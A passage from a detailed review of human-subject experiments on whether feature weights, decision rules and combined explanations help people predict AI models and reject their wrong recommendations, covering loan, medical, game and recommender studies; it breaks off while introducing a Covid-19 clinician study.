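| Toronto hydraulic plant | Direct | Slightly more acceptance with weights | No detectable difference | Weights, slightly |
| Cau and Spano, loans | Direct | No separate result; overall accuracy similar | No separate result; overall accuracy similar | Neither |
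| Cau and Spano, loans and hiring | Direct for loans; mixed with global summaries for hiring | More acceptance with weights | No clear average difference (low confidence only) | Weights, for right recommendations |
| Silva and colleagues, everyday questions | Direct (weights and decision trees) | No significant difference in choices | No significant difference in choices; less agreement with weights | Weights, in ratings only |
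| Alufaisan and colleagues, reoffending and income | Indirect (rules and no explanation) | No significant effect of rules | No significant effect of rules | Neither |
| van der Waa and colleagues, insulin doses | Indirect (rules and no explanation) | More acceptance with rules, pooled with wrong ones | More acceptance with rules, pooled with right ones | Neither |
| Apartment prices and film genres | Indirect (weights and no explanation) | Little effect on films | Weaker correction for apartments, fewer acceptances for films | Conflicting |

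## Tests of whether people can predict the model from weights or rules

Many experiments on explanations test whether people can predict what the model will do, without asking them to accept or reject a recommendation. In forward simulation, participants predict the model's output for a case. In counterfactual simulation, they work out how the output changes when an input changes. Some researchers choose the change and ask for the new output, while others ask participants to find a change that reverses the output.

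These tests isolate what people have learned about the model, whereas accepting a recommendation also depends on how much someone trusts the aid and what they know about the subject. The correct answer in a simulation test is whatever the model computes, so researchers don't need to know the truth about each case. They also learn something from every trial, not just the few with wrong recommendations. Being able to predict the model can be useful in itself. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a defence lawyer who wants to check a client's risk score and argue about how much a small change in the client's details would alter it.

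Testing people is slow, so some researchers now use language models in place of participants. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these simulators can make their predictions without using the explanation, in which case a high score is no evidence that the explanation was useful.

### Predicting a loan decision from each format

Suppose a reader has studied the feature weights for the loan applicant with a 45% debt ratio. The reader must now predict the aid's answer for a second applicant, who has an income of €38,000, a debt ratio of 42% and one missed payment.

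In the first applicant's table, a debt ratio 15 points above average added 15 points of risk, or one point of risk per point of debt ratio. An income €8,000 below average added 4 points, or half a point per €1,000. Having 0.4 fewer missed payments than average subtracted 2 points, or five points per missed payment. At these rates, the second applicant gets +12 for debt, +6 for income and +3 for the missed payment. Adding these to the average risk of 20% gives 41%, so the reader predicts a refusal.

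The rule is much quicker. The debt ratio is at least 40% and income is at most €45,000, so the aid will refuse.

Now suppose the reader has to say how low the debt ratio must be for the aid to stop recommending refusal. A reader with the weights can work out that the risk has to drop by 11 points, which requires a debt ratio of 31%. A reader with the rule will probably choose 39%, just below the threshold, but the model would then compute a risk of 38% and the aid would still recommend refusal. The rule is easier to use for forward simulation but misleading for counterfactual simulation. The weights give the right answer here only because the model is linear. With a more complicated model, weights from one applicant could give the wrong answer for the next.

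### Students with anchors or LIME weights

In their 2018 paper on anchors, Ribeiro and colleagues tested how well 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course could predict the outputs of three models. One model predicted income, another predicted reoffending, and the third answered questions about two photographs. For income and reoffending, students first browsed ten of the model's predictions and then predicted its output for ten new cases. They predicted ten more after seeing one explanation and another ten after seeing a second. Each student used anchors for one dataset and LIME weights for the other. Students were told to predict only when very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know".

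The last column of the table is not in the paper. It is the product of the two columns before it, and it estimates how many of all the cases students predicted correctly.

| Task | Explanations seen | Ventured a prediction | Right when they did | Right out of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | None | 79.6% | 54.8% | 44% |
| Income | One LIME | 89.2% | 68.3% | 61% |
| Income | One anchor | 43.1% | 100.0% | 43% |
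| Income | Two LIME | 78.5% | 89.9% | 71% |
| Income | Two anchors | 62.3% | 87.4% | 54% |
| Reoffending | None | 63.5% | 83.1% | 53% |
| Reoffending | One LIME | 55.4% | 98.1% | 54% |
| Reoffending | One anchor | 24.6% | 97.8% | 24% |
| Reoffending | Two LIME | 63.1% | 72.9% | 46% |
| Reoffending | Two anchors | 45.4% | 95.8% | 43% |

Students with anchors were rarely wrong when they chose to make a prediction. For the two photographs, they were right 93.0% and 98.9% of the time, compared with 57.5% and 76.3% for students with LIME weights. Students were also faster with anchors. With one explanation on the income task, they took 13 seconds per prediction with anchors and 29 with LIME weights. Most students (21 of 26) preferred anchors.

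But students with LIME weights predicted more cases correctly in all six comparisons, including those for both photographs (about 41% of questions for each, against 30% and 27% with anchors). On the income task with two explanations, both groups got about 8% of all cases wrong, so students with weights made more correct predictions without making more mistakes. Anchors mainly helped students recognise when they didn't know enough to predict the model. That matters if a confident mistake would be harmful, but it isn't the same as understanding more of the model's behavior.

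Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, argue that this design's "I don't know" option favors explanations that apply to only a few cases. They also argue that students could do well by guessing the true answer, because a reasonably accurate model usually gives it.

### Five kinds of explanation for film reviews and incomes

In their own experiment, Hase and Bansal required participants to predict the model's output for every case. They chose cases so that the model was wrong on half of them, which meant that someone who always expected the model to be right would score 50%. Thirty-two undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics took a total of 39 tests and made more than 2,100 predictions. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted income from a table of personal details.

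For forward simulation, students studied 16 cases with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same 16 cases with explanations and predicted the new cases again. For counterfactual simulation, they saw a case with its output and predicted the output for an edited version, first without an explanation of the original and then with one.

Besides LIME and anchors, the researchers tested prototypes, which compare a case with a typical example the model has learned, and decision-boundary explanations, which list edits to the input that would reverse the output. A composite display included all four. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the half-width of its 95% interval. The first two columns of results group the predictions one way, and the last two group the same predictions another way.

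| Explanation | Film reviews | Income table | Forward simulation | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | **+11.3 ± 8.8** | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchors | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototypes | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | **+9.5 ± 8.6** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

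Only the two results in bold are statistically significant, and 20 comparisons would produce about one such result by chance. No group repeated the test without explanations, so practice may account for part of the gains. The result for LIME on the income table is the best evidence here that weights help people predict a model. It doesn't show that weights are better than rules, because the 6-point difference between LIME and anchors has an interval of roughly −6 to 19.

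The composite display did not clearly help with either kind of data. On the income table, its estimated effect was 11 points lower than that of LIME alone, although the interval for the difference was about −24 to 3. Students may have had too much to take in, particularly in the forward test, where they couldn't look back at the explained cases while predicting. Since the composite contained four explanations, its result is weak evidence about the effect of showing weights with a single rule.

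Students nevertheless gave LIME and the composite the highest average ratings on both kinds of data. They rated from 1 to 7 how well the explanations showed the reasons for the model's output. These ratings had no detectable relation to usefulness. A rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 percentage points for reviews and between −2.6 and 5.3 for incomes.

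One failure shows why the model's output on an edited case can be hard to predict. The model had judged a review positive, and the anchor was the single word "bittersweet". The edited version replaced that word with "teary", so the anchor no longer applied and gave no information about the new output. LIME gave small weights to the words that changed, which suggested that the output would stay positive, but it became negative. After seeing their explanations, only 7 of 13 students predicted the change.

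People can also give good ratings when they understand the model poorly. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to use highlighted sections of a graph to predict how a simulated AI would classify artificial time series. The highlights overlapped the section that decided the classification by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Accuracy was lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but even at 100% only some participants predicted well. Participants' ratings tracked their accuracy only at 100% overlap. Some participants predicted accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used.

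### Reasoning about wine and mushrooms

In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) ran a larger comparison of weights and rules, using global explanations. They recruited 340 people on Prolific after excluding another 300 who failed questions about how to read the displays. An AI classified wines by quality or mushrooms by edibility, using six features. Participants saw the weights of a linear model, a decision tree, or one of the two chosen at random on each trial. The linear model and the tree were simplified copies of the AI that matched it on 90% of the test cases. Participants predicted the AI's output in 40 trials and, in 40 others, tried to reverse it by changing one feature. The explanation was visible in half of the trials; otherwise they relied on memory.

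The researchers first listened to 24 students thinking aloud. With weights, some students multiplied each value by its weight and roughly added up the results, often ignoring small contributions. Others skipped the arithmetic, remembered which features pushed the output in each direction, and checked whether those values looked high or low. With a tree, students started at the top and compared one value after another with its threshold. When the tree was hidden, they sometimes recalled the wrong feature or number. One student compared a value with 0.56 when the threshold was 0.72.

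To reverse an output with weights, students calculated how much the total had to change and divided that amount by the weight of one feature, or they changed an influential feature until the difference felt large enough. With a tree, they moved a value across a threshold, usually one at the top or bottom of the path. With either format, some repeated a change from an earlier trial, whether or not it suited the new case.

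| Test | Weights | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Predict wine, explanation hidden | 72.3% | 63.9% |
| Predict mushrooms, explanation visible | 65.6% | 78.7% |
| Reverse the output for wine | 43.6% | 26.8% |
| Reverse the output for mushrooms | No significant difference | No significant difference |

When the tree was hidden and people had to rely on memory, their accuracy fell from 78.7% to 63.9% for mushrooms and from 74.8% to 63.9% for wine. Hiding the weights made no significant difference. The researchers think weights suited wine because its features have a fairly linear relationship with the output. The relationships for mushrooms are less linear, and the mushroom tree was also slightly smaller.

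A model's size can affect how well people predict its output as much as its format does. Slack and colleagues asked 1,000 people to work through decision trees, linear models and small neural networks by hand, and accuracy fell as the number of operations rose. Inputs to the same tree could require different numbers of operations, such as 17 for one that led to a shallow branch and 32 for one that led to a deep branch.

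To investigate why the formats differed, Rawshan and colleagues built CoXAM, a computer model of a person reading the explanations. It stores weights, thresholds and branches as separate memories, and recalls those it has used often and recently more easily. It learns to favor strategies with a high value of

$$V=U-\gamma T$$

where *U* is the probability that the strategy gives the right answer, *T* is the expected time and γ is how much the person minds spending time. After the researchers fitted CoXAM to each participant, its average accuracy in the various conditions was typically within 2 percentage points of people's for forward simulation and within 5 or 6 for counterfactual simulation. This shows that the strategies *could* have produced the results, but not that participants used them in the proportions CoXAM estimated.

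In CoXAM's simulations for wine, judging features by whether they looked high or low was right 73% of the time, while rough arithmetic was right only 48% of the time. Arithmetic did better for mushrooms (63% against 53%), where the numbers were easier to handle. The simulations may also explain the poor results with the wine tree. When the tree was shown, moving a value across one of its thresholds reversed the tree's own output in 61% of trials but the AI's output in only 33%. As with the loan applicant moved to a debt ratio of 39%, crossing the displayed threshold often didn't change the AI's output.

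### From predicting the model to catching its errors

To catch a wrong recommendation, an operator has to compare it with an independent idea of the right answer. The operator can already see the recommendation, so doesn't need to predict it. A loan officer might correctly predict every refusal and still know nothing about which applicants will repay. The officer would then have no basis for accepting right recommendations more often than wrong ones, and *d′* would be zero. A colleague who knew which applicants would repay could catch every error without understanding the model.

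Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, make this argument formally. Let *f*(*x*) be the true answer for a case and *g*(*x*) the model's answer. The model is wrong when

$$f(x)\neq g(x)$$

LIME, SHAP and similar methods compute explanations from *g* alone, so people can learn about *g* from an explanation but get no new evidence about *f*. The researchers conclude that people who can already see the model's answer need some knowledge of the task for such an explanation to help them recognise errors. Their example is an alien who understands no human language. The alien could learn from a highlighted "basketball" that the model associates this string of letters with sport, but not whether the association is correct.

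The proof assumes that the model's answer is already the best its information allows. Real displays can help a little more than the proof implies, because they may show that a case was close. In the experiment on incomes and biographies by Chen, Liao and colleagues, nearly balanced weights were much more common in wrong recommendations than in right ones. Someone who knows nothing about the subject could use that pattern to decide which cases to send for a second opinion, although they still wouldn't know the right answer.

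In the apartment-price experiments, people who saw the coefficients could predict the model's prices accurately but were usually worse at correcting its mistakes. In the insulin experiments, rules helped people name the factor behind a recommendation but did not significantly improve other participants' decisions.

Simulation tests often keep people from using the knowledge they would need to catch errors. Rawshan and colleagues labelled the outputs "Type 1" and "Type 2" instead of naming wine quality or edibility, so that participants would rely less on what they already knew. This is sensible in a test of how well people read an explanation, but it means that a participant who thinks a mushroom looks poisonous can't tell whether the AI is wrong to call it "Type 2".

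One study came closer to testing whether people can both predict a model's answer and recognize when it is wrong. Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023), in *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, gave 46 people with experience in machine learning or data science LIME or SHAP weights for apartments in three price classes. The test included apartments that the model had misclassified. Of the 22 participants with SHAP, 15 often named the true class but failed to predict the model's wrong answer. The researchers then showed participants explanations of other misclassified apartments and of counterfactual cases, and repeated the test. The number who got both the true class and the model's answer right rose from 4 to 15 of 24 with LIME and from 7 to 12 of 22 with SHAP. Because the questions and apartments were the same both times, some of the improvement may be due to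 practice.

Chen, Feng and colleagues tested the effect of background knowledge by asking 242 people to judge incomes from age and education. Participants agreed with the aid 71% of the time when these were labelled "feature A" and "feature B", compared with 54% when they knew what the features were. Among people who considered education more important than age, agreement with the same predictions was 91% when the display highlighted education and 84% when it highlighted age. An explanation that conflicted with their beliefs made them more sceptical, but the study measured agreement, so it doesn't show that their scepticism was justified.

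Understanding the model is most useful when an operator knows something that conflicts with its reasoning. Suppose an aid calls a pump normal and displays this rule:

IF oil temperature is below 70 °C, THEN normal.

The engineer on shift knows that this type of pump starts to fail at 60 °C, and the reading is 65 °C. Without the rule, the engineer might assume that the aid classified the pump as normal because of readings from other sensors. The rule shows that a temperature of 65 °C was enough for that classification, which gives the engineer a good reason to reject it. If the reading were 50 °C, the threshold would be just as wrong, but it would give the engineer no reason to doubt that the pump was normal. Feature weights could show that the 65 °C reading made the aid more likely to classify the pump as normal, which might also make the engineer suspicious, but they wouldn't reveal the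 false threshold.

Counterfactual simulation helps when an input is wrong. The loan officer who knows that an applicant has paid off a car loan still needs to work out whether correcting the debt ratio changes the recommendation. If the true ratio were 40% instead of 45%, the weights would imply a risk of 32%, and the aid would still recommend refusal. If the true ratio were 28%, as in the original example, the aid would not recommend refusal. The officer can tell from the rule that a ratio of 40% still leads to a refusal, but not what the aid would recommend at 28%.

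## Experiments that show two explanations together

Feature weights and a decision rule together could help an operator catch errors that neither would reveal alone. Only the Toronto experiment on the hydraulic plant compared this combination with each of its parts, and it found no significant differences. Hase and Bansal's composite and a more recent loan dashboard included weights and rules among several other explanations. With the loan dashboard, people accepted more wrong recommendations than they did with no explanation. The other experiments tested different pairs, such as a heat map with a written explanation. Their results are mixed and apply to weights and rules only by analogy.

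### The arguments for and against a second explanation

Each explanation can provide information that the other omits. Suppose the loan officer learns that the applicant with the 45% debt ratio earns €50,000 instead of €42,000, and nothing else in the file changes. The rule required an income of at most €45,000, so an officer who has only the rule may think there is no longer a reason to refuse the loan. An officer who also has the weights can see that income added only 4 points to the 37% risk. The corrected risk is 33%, which is above the 30% cut-off, so the aid would still recommend refusal.

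Some researchers also hope that a conflict between two explanations will warn people of a problem. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) treats contradictions between rules and weights as signals to investigate. But both explanations come from the same model, so they can agree on a wrong recommendation, as they do when the credit file is out of date. When they conflict, one of the explanations may be wrong rather than the recommendation.

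Conflicts between explanations are also common. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues cite interviews in which data scientists described them as a normal part of their work, and *Dissenting Explanations* (2023) cites evidence that explanation methods disagree more about complex models. If conflicts accompany right recommendations nearly as often as wrong ones, they won't help an operator much to detect the wrong ones.

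A second explanation takes time to read and may look like extra evidence. An officer who sees the debt ratio at the top of the table and again in the rule may think that two sources have confirmed the refusal, although the table and the rule come from the same model.

### A loan dashboard with weights, a rule and three other explanations

In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) asked 306 people to judge whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants answered alone, saw the aid's advice and then gave a final answer. The aid was right about seven of the ten.

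One group saw only the advice. A second group had a dashboard with five tabs. One tab showed SHAP weights, and another showed the path through a decision tree that led to the advice, which amounts to a decision rule. The other three showed the general effect of a feature, the smallest change that would reverse the advice, and the aid's answer for a profile that the user could edit. Three more groups got the same explanations through different chat assistants. The first assistant followed a script, the second also referred to the features that the participant had considered important, and the third used the language model GPT-4.

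The two acceptance columns in the table are calculated from the paper's averages for accuracy and agreement, and the paper does not report them. The calculation is possible because the question had only two answers and the aid was wrong three times in ten.

| Display | Accepts right advice | Accepts wrong advice | Keeps a right first answer against wrong advice | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
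| No explanation | 76% | 70% | 57% | 62% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 86% | 85% | 29% | 65% | 34 min |
| Scripted assistant | 90% | 87% | 23% | 67% | 52 min |
| Assistant using the person's own reasons | 85% | 85% | 26% | 64% | 45 min |
| GPT-4 assistant | 87% | 93% | 11% | 63% | 62 min |

With the dashboard, correct rejection fell from about 30% to 15%. Average accuracy was slightly higher because people also accepted more right advice, but the differences in accuracy were not significant. People kept a right first answer significantly less often with the dashboard and with each of the three assistants. Each person saw only three wrong recommendations, so the individual scores are rough, but the pattern is consistent across the four groups.

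People with the dashboard also spent about 50% longer on the study, so they didn't simply ignore the explanations and accept the advice to save time. He et al. suggest that the explanations gave people an illusion of understanding. Participants who thought they understood the aid better tended to rely on it more when it was wrong. The GPT-4 assistant produced the most overreliance, and its users were the worst at naming the features that mattered most to the aid.

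This result is a reason to be cautious about dashboards, but it doesn't show that combining weights with a rule was the cause. No group saw only weights or only a rule, and either might have been just as persuasive as the two together. Participants looked at one tab at a time and chose which to open, so some may never have compared the weights with the tree path.

### Highlighted features and similar photographs of birds

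Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, compared a combination of two explanations with each one alone, although neither was a rule. They asked 274 people to identify birds in 12 photographs, using reference pictures of each species. An aid that was right about seven of the photographs then suggested an answer, and participants could change theirs.

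The experiment had four displays. The first had no explanation, and the second used SHAP to highlight the parts of the photograph that had influenced the aid. The third showed the two most similar photographs from the aid's training data. The fourth combined the two explanations by applying the SHAP highlights to those photographs.

| Display | Corrects a wrong first answer after right advice | Abandons a right first answer after wrong advice | Final accuracy |
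|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 41.1% | 11.2% | 66.9% |
| Features | 33.1% | 16.3% | 65.5% |
| Examples | 49.0% | 20.7% | 65.4% |
| Features and examples | 50.4% | 27.3% | 63.4% |

People who saw examples, with or without highlights, abandoned correct answers significantly more often than people who saw no explanation (95% interval for the difference, 1.0 to 24.6 percentage points). They also followed correct advice more often than people who saw only highlights. Examples therefore seem to have made people more willing to change their answers, whether or not the advice was correct.

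The combined display had the worst result on wrong advice, but Casolin and colleagues found no significant difference between it and examples alone. If the groups were equal in size, a rough 95% interval for the extra harm from adding highlights to examples runs from −4 to 17 points, so the combination may have been no worse than examples alone, or considerably worse.

A second test helps explain why the examples were persuasive. Participants tried to guess the aid's suggestion for four new photographs from the explanation alone. When the suggestion was wrong and both examples showed the suggested species, people with examples guessed it more often than people with highlights, by 33.6 points. Two photographs of the suggested species make the suggestion easy to guess, and also easy to believe, because the researchers' method picks photographs that the model treats as similar to the one in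 question.

The researchers designed the combined display to repeat roughly the same information in two forms, and they suspect it overloaded people. A rule adds thresholds that weights don't contain, so showing weights with a rule would be less repetitive. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the drawbacks of redundant explanations than about the benefits of complementary ones.

### Heat maps and written explanations of chest X-rays

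*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) reported a more favorable result for combining two explanations. The participants were 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. For each of 80 X-rays, 20 with each of four displays, they decided whether the finding suggested by an aid was present. The aid was right 70% of the time.

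One display gave only the suggestion. Another added a saliency map, a heat map that highlights the image regions that most influenced the model, much as feature weights rank the inputs in a table. A third instead added a sentence or two describing the evidence for the finding, in the style of a radiologist's report. The fourth added both the map and the text.

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between displays. When the aid was wrong, however, people were 7.3 percentage points less accurate with text alone than with both explanations, and 6.2 points less accurate than with a map alone. Adding a map to the text therefore reduced overreliance. Kayser and colleagues do not report that people did better with both explanations than with unexplained advice across all the wrong recommendations, so the map may only have offset harm caused by the text.

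Participants took hardly any longer to decide with both explanations (43.1 seconds on average) than with text alone (42.8 seconds). With no explanation, they took 36.0 seconds. They nevertheless ranked text alone best on average. They also thought the aid with maps was 17% less accurate than the aid with text, although the two were equally accurate.

### How the explanation's own correctness changed the result

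An explanation can contain true or false statements about a patient whether or not the advice is right. Three radiologists rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how much of its content was clinically correct. A faithful explanation can still get a low rating, because the model's reasoning may be medically wrong. Kayser and colleagues divided the cases into four kinds:

| Advice | Explanation more correct | Explanation less correct |
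|---|---|---|
| Right | Convincing: people accept right advice | Confusing: people doubt right advice |
| Wrong | Misleading: people accept wrong advice | Revealing: people notice the error |

In one case, the aid wrongly suggested a partly collapsed lung and gave explanations that the radiologists had rated poorly. Participants who saw these explanations caught the error more often than those who saw only the suggestion. In another case, the aid wrongly suggested bleeding in the lung but gave highly rated explanations, and participants tended to agree with it. Across all the wrong suggestions with relatively correct explanations, participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree when they saw text explanations than when they saw none.

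The combined display did best in the convincing and revealing cases, where the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the advice. Accuracy there was 7.1 points higher than with text alone and 4.5 points higher than with maps alone. The paper gives the gain over no explanation as 4.3 points in one place and 6.3 in another. In the confusing and misleading cases, the combined display lowered accuracy by 3.9 points (p = 0.06).

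When shown both explanations, people seem to have judged the advice largely by how good the explanations were. This helps only if good explanations usually accompany correct advice. By the paper's estimates, the combined display would raise overall accuracy if convincing and revealing cases made up more than about 38% or 48% of all cases, depending on which figure for the gain is correct. The researchers chose cases to cover the full range of explanation quality, so the proportion in a real hospital could be quite different.

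The same four cases can arise with weights and rules. The out-of-date credit file is a revealing case for an officer who knows the true debt ratio. But if the ratio really is 45% and the loan is guaranteed by a wealthy relative the model has no data on, every fact on the screen is true and the explanation makes a wrong refusal look reasonable. Showing the debt ratio in both the weights and the rule won't help the officer think of the relative.

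### Better understanding of a game, at a cost

*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) provides the best evidence that combining two explanations can teach people something. In the study, 124 people watched an agent, a program that had learned by trial and error, play a simple strategy game. The agent controlled a tank and chose which object on the map to attack. Participants predicted each of 14 choices, then saw what the agent did. Three of the four groups also saw an explanation.

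One group saw saliency maps of the objects that had influenced the agent. Another saw bars showing how many points the agent expected to gain or lose from each type of event, such as destroying an enemy fort. A third saw both. The bars split the expected score into parts, somewhat as feature weights split a prediction, but neither explanation included a decision rule.

At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions. Only the group that saw both explanations scored significantly higher than the group that saw none (p = 0.005). The difference, calculated from the printed analysis, was about 23 points on a scale where naming four basic principles earned 100. Each explanation seems to have helped. Participants who saw the bars scored significantly higher than those who didn't (p = 0.012), and the same comparison for the maps was close to significant (p = 0.086).

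The agent wrongly expected heavy penalties for damaging friendly objects even when it was attacking an enemy. Only eight participants described this flaw, and all eight had seen the bars. The bars made the flaw visible, and a person didn't need both explanations to find it.

The combined display was also demanding, with a set of maps for each type of reward and up to four times as many maps as the maps-only group saw. Its users felt more rushed than the results for the separate explanations would predict. At three of the 14 decisions, people with both explanations made the worst predictions and people with none made the best. At one of these, a participant without explanations correctly guessed that the tank would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while a participant with both tried to weigh several factors and chose wrongly. Anderson and colleagues did not ask anyone to accept or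 reject advice, so the better descriptions don't show that people would catch more errors.

### Slower checks of recommended papers

In *Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems*, Radensky, Downey and colleagues studied a system that recommends research papers. A local explanation listed two to four terms that had led the system to recommend a particular paper. A global explanation listed the terms with the most influence on the whole feed. Both explanations are feature weights, so they differ in scope but not in format.

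In a controlled study, 30 computer-science researchers looked for irrelevant papers among six recommendations and tried to find a relevant paper that the system would rank too low. They found about as many errors with both explanations as with either one alone.

People were slower with both explanations, but only on a feed about misinformation on social media. They took longer to check for irrelevant papers than people with only the global explanation (p = 0.020) or only the local one (p = 0.045). They also took longer than the global group to find the paper that the system had undervalued (p = 0.018). The global list made that error fairly easy to see, because it gave a high weight to "covid" in a feed meant to cover all misinformation.

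Only seven or eight people used each display on this feed, and the researchers had not planned to compare times. The other feed showed no such difference, and a follow-up with time limits found no clear advantage for any display. The study is therefore weak evidence that two explanations slow people down, and no evidence that they make people miss more errors.

### Do people notice when explanations conflict?

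*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tests the effect of showing people agreement, though between two partial assessments rather than two explanations. Some participants saw overall advice on a used car's price along with two separate assessments, one based on photographs and one on technical details. When the two assessments agreed, people followed the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. When they conflicted, people behaved much as they did without the separate assessments.

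The researchers had chosen cars for which the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed, so it was a mistake to rely on agreement but not to ignore conflict. The experiment supports the worry that people take agreement as proof that the advice is right, but it can't show whether they would use a conflict that did indicate an error.

Earlier research has produced mixed results. The same paper describes an experiment in which people relied less on an aid when a second opinion disagreed with it, whether or not the aid was right. In another experiment it describes, inconsistencies within an explanation reduced reliance specifically on wrong answers. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) describes work in which incorrect pictures and incorrect text misled people more when they appeared together, while a conflict between picture and text made people question the aid.

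### Tools that join SHAP values with rules

Three recent papers describe charts that show both weights and rules. In the 2025 paper *A Hybrid Human-Centric approach to combining Rule-based and Attribute based Explanations*, Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and Andrienko trained a random forest to recognise what fishing boats were doing from their movements. They extracted 9,939 rules from its 100 trees and displayed them as a grid, with a row for each feature and a column for each range of values. Darker cells showed ranges that appeared in more rules, and a red bar beside each row showed the feature's average SHAP value.

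The bars added information that the rules lacked. Distance from port appeared in many rules for "forward movement" but had a low SHAP value, so a reader who judged its importance by counting rules would have overestimated it.

Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and Andrienko (2026), in *Going Beyond Model-Centric XAI towards Human-Centric Explanations*, put the weights inside the grid. A red cell means that values in that range push the model towards a class, and a blue cell means that they push it away. A square in the cell grows with the number of rules that include the range. Panels for LIME and two versions of SHAP appear side by side. For the loan model, part of such a display might contain these figures, with invented numbers of rules:

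| Range | Average contribution to the risk | Rules for "refuse" that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio 40–50% | +15 points (red) | 310 (large square) |
| Debt ratio 10–20% | −15 points (blue) | 20 (small square) |
| Income €60,000–70,000 | −7.5 points (blue) | 240 (large square) |

In the last row, a high income lowers the risk but appears in many rules for refusal. Both figures could be correct, because the forest may refuse very few high earners and need many detailed rules to pick them out. A large blue cell is therefore a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't by itself show that the model or either explanation is wrong.

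The methods contradicted each other on the fishing data. According to TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for tree-based models, a straight path counted against "forward movement", but according to the rules, LIME and the other version of SHAP, it counted towards it. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues accepted the result that most of the methods gave, because a boat moving forward usually travels in a fairly straight line. They also suggest giving less weight to a method that regularly conflicts with the others and with expert knowledge.

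An expert who discards explanations because they look implausible could discard one that would have revealed a fault. TreeSHAP calculates its values from the trees themselves, so an odd result may reflect something odd in the model.

These displays also average over many cases, so a loan officer would still need the weights and rule for the applicant on the screen.

Nobody has yet reported whether people reject more wrong recommendations with these tools. The two papers on fishing boats illustrate the tools with case studies. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues extended the tool to credit and weather data in *XALIGN* and asked three specialists to evaluate it. They considered it useful for finding influential features and avoiding too much trust in predictions, but the one without a background in explainable AI had more trouble connecting the rules with the weights.

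## Studies with clinicians, fraud analysts and other professionals

Professionals know more about their work than most online participants do, so they should be better at noticing when an explanation makes no sense. There is little evidence on whether this helps them reject wrong recommendations. Besides the doctors' study of saliency maps and text, only one of the larger experiments gave professionals wrong recommendations with several kinds of explanation and reported the results for each kind. Clinicians in that experiment did worst when the display listed influential features, though the difference from unexplained advice could easily be due to chance. Most of the other studies measured opinions, used only correct advice or pooled the results for right and wrong advice.

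### Choosing an antidepressant

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, asked 220 clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose drugs for invented patients with depression. Each clinician judged five cases alone and 12 with a simulated aid. The 12 cases were split evenly among four displays, and each display was used for two right recommendations and one wrong one.

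One display had no explanation. The second had a placebo explanation, a general remark that the aid used diagnostic codes. The third highlighted four features of the patient's history. The fourth listed prescribing heuristics from two experts, such as favoring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia.

Five specialists had rated 24 drugs for each patient as a poor (0), fair (0.5) or best (1) choice. Clinicians averaged 0.357 without the aid. Their averages with it were:

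| Display | Right recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Features | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing heuristics | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Clinicians scored significantly below their unaided average only when wrong advice was displayed with features (p = 0.004). But that comparison combines the effect of the features with the effect of the advice. Clinicians scored only 0.036 lower when wrong advice came with features than when it came without an explanation, and the printed intervals imply a range for this difference from about 0.10 lower to 0.03 higher.

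The heuristics are rules about good prescribing, whereas decision rules usually describe the model's behavior. This could make the heuristics more useful for catching errors. For example, one of the wrong recommendations was venlafaxine for a patient with hypertensive heart disease. A heuristic that advised against the drug for such patients would be direct evidence of a mistake, whereas a list of features would show only what had influenced the aid. Clinicians scored higher with heuristics than with features when the advice was wrong, but this difference, too, could be due to chance.

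Jacobs and colleagues recruited participants over two days, partly through social media, and some may have answered carelessly. Clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, close to the roughly 4% expected from picking one of the 24 drugs at random. Those with no familiarity chose it 34% of the time. Careless answers would make any real difference between displays harder to detect.

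### Ten doctors and the model's mistakes about Covid patients

*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) also included wrong predictions. Ten doctors at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, each reviewed ten real Covid-19 patients. A model predicted whether each patient needed a hospital bed or could go home, and it was wrong for half of them. The doctors saw SHAP weights, a small decision tree that translates into IF-THEN rules, and a diagram from a second type of model. They said whether they agreed with the prediction only after seeing all three.

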